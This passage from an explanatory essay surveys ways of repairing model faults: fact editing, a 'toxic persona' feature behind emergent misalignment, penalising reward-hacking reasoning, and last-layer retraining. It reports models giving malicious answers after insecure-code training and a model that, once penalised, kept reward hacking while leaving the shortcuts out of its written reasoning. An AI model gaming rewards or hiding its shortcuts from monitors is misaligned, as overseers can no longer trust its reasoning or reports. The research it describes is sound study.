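The side effects follow from the same formula. Any other key k receives a fraction (uᵀk) / (uᵀk\*) of the change. Suppose u and k\* are both (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change. If that subject is the Louvre, the edit may also move the model's answer about its location towards Rome. In tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer to about 96 per cent of reworded questions, while its score on facts about similar subjects fell only from about 78 to 75 per cent.

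This seemed to show that locating a fact helps to correct it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by tracing facts in the same way and editing them at different layers. How strongly the tracing pointed to a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but some layers were better for editing almost regardless of where the tracing had located the fact.

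The two experiments test different things. Tracing finds where restoring information brings an answer back, while editing needs a place where new information can override the old. This is less surprising given Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over many neurons. An engineer can therefore correct a fact without knowing where the model stores it, and may not benefit from knowing.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods with a reported success rate of about 97 per cent succeeded only 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding tokens at each step of its answer, so one mistake could not lead to others. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, so a company with thousands of facts to update could not rely on them.

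### A feature for a bad persona

Some faults affect a model's general behaviour rather than its knowledge of one fact. In 2025 researchers found that training GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause.

Researchers ran the model on 44 questions before and after the harmful training and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased. For each of the top 1,000, they added the feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused malicious answers. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting its direction from a misaligned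 model's activations reduced malicious answers.

This is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour. The feature also gave an early warning. It was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0 on the test for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared only when 25 per cent of the health advice examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were bad. An engineer who monitored the feature could have stopped the training before the test detected any malicious answers.

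The most practical repair was to retrain the model on correct examples, without using the feature. This took 35 steps, with four examples in each. Retraining on secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1 per cent, and retraining on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour did not return fully to their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had corrected the malicious answers better than the original fault of writing insecure code.

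Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it reliably and had a copy of the model from before a short period of training. The people investigating the sycophantic update also had an earlier version, but they had not known to test for the fault.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Adding a single feature made one well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, whereas harmful training produced a rate of 35 per cent at most. Subtracting the right feature could cut the rate in a misaligned model to about 1 per cent. But in two of the models, subtracting the feature that caused the most misbehaviour did not work as a repair across the different kinds of harmful training.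 Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for facts.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to find where the features came from. Among a million web documents, those that activated the harmful features were most often stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. Filtering out the suspicious documents might therefore not correct the fault.

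### Penalising what the model writes

Models that reason in writing seem easier to correct, because people can read how they reach an answer. If a model writes that it will cheat on a test, its developer can penalise that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that did this. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) became 61 per cent less frequent.

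Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that did not appear in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If both figures describe the same cases, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number missing from the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

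A developer who checked the repair by reading the reasoning would have concluded that it worked. But the penalty left the fault in place and changed the evidence used to notice it, so each later check would have been less reliable. The sycophancy update had a related problem, because users' approval was part of both the training reward and the evidence that the update was good.

### Retraining only the last layer

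A mistake can be repaired without being understood, and the best example comes from image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used Waterbirds, a data set made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, about 95 per cent of the birds are on the matching background, and only 56 waterbirds appear on land.

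An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these images had an average accuracy of 98.1 per cent, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training. Its accuracy on the worst combination was only 74.9 per cent. But the network had learned to recognise both the birds and the backgrounds. Even a network trained without any mismatched pictures correctly classified at least 94 per cent of each kind of bird on a plain grey background.

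The fault was therefore mostly in how the last layer weighted the features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "waterbird" is

2 × (bird looks like a waterbird) + 3 ×

where each feature is 1 for yes and −1 for no. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. If retraining changes the weights to 3 and 0.5, the score becomes 2.5 and the answer is right. Nobody has to find out which of the network's 2,048 final features represent water, because training on balanced data finds useful weights automatically.

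Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations.

| Data set | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour in photographs | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences conflict | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
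| Toxic comments | Groups of people mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The repair takes little computation and only a small amount of extra data. It reduces average accuracy, because the shortcut helps on data like the training set. On Waterbirds, the average error rate rises from 1.9 to 5.8 per cent. That is worth accepting if the mix of backgrounds will change, but a user whose pictures always resemble the training data would be better off with the original network.

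Checking only the worst group can also hide damage elsewhere. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, some with a patch beside the lesion. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The paper expresses doubt that retraining the last layer removes every unwanted feature from the network's decisions. The method also can't recover something the network never learned. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' hardest tests, the network had to tell cars from trucks, but an easily recognised digit always matched the right answer during training. The network learned so little about the vehicles that retraining the last layer could not make up for it.

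Retraining the last layer avoids most of the work of locating the fault inside the network, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is. Every image in the balanced set needs a label for both the bird and the background. Later work that Kirichenko and colleagues describe reduces the need for background labels by giving more weight to withheld training images that the network handles badly. This can help only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of those images.

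Hospitals record where they take each X-ray, so Zech and colleagues could balance their data once they suspected that the source mattered. Nobody had recorded which PASCAL photographs carried a tag, and nobody had a reason to until Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the heat maps.
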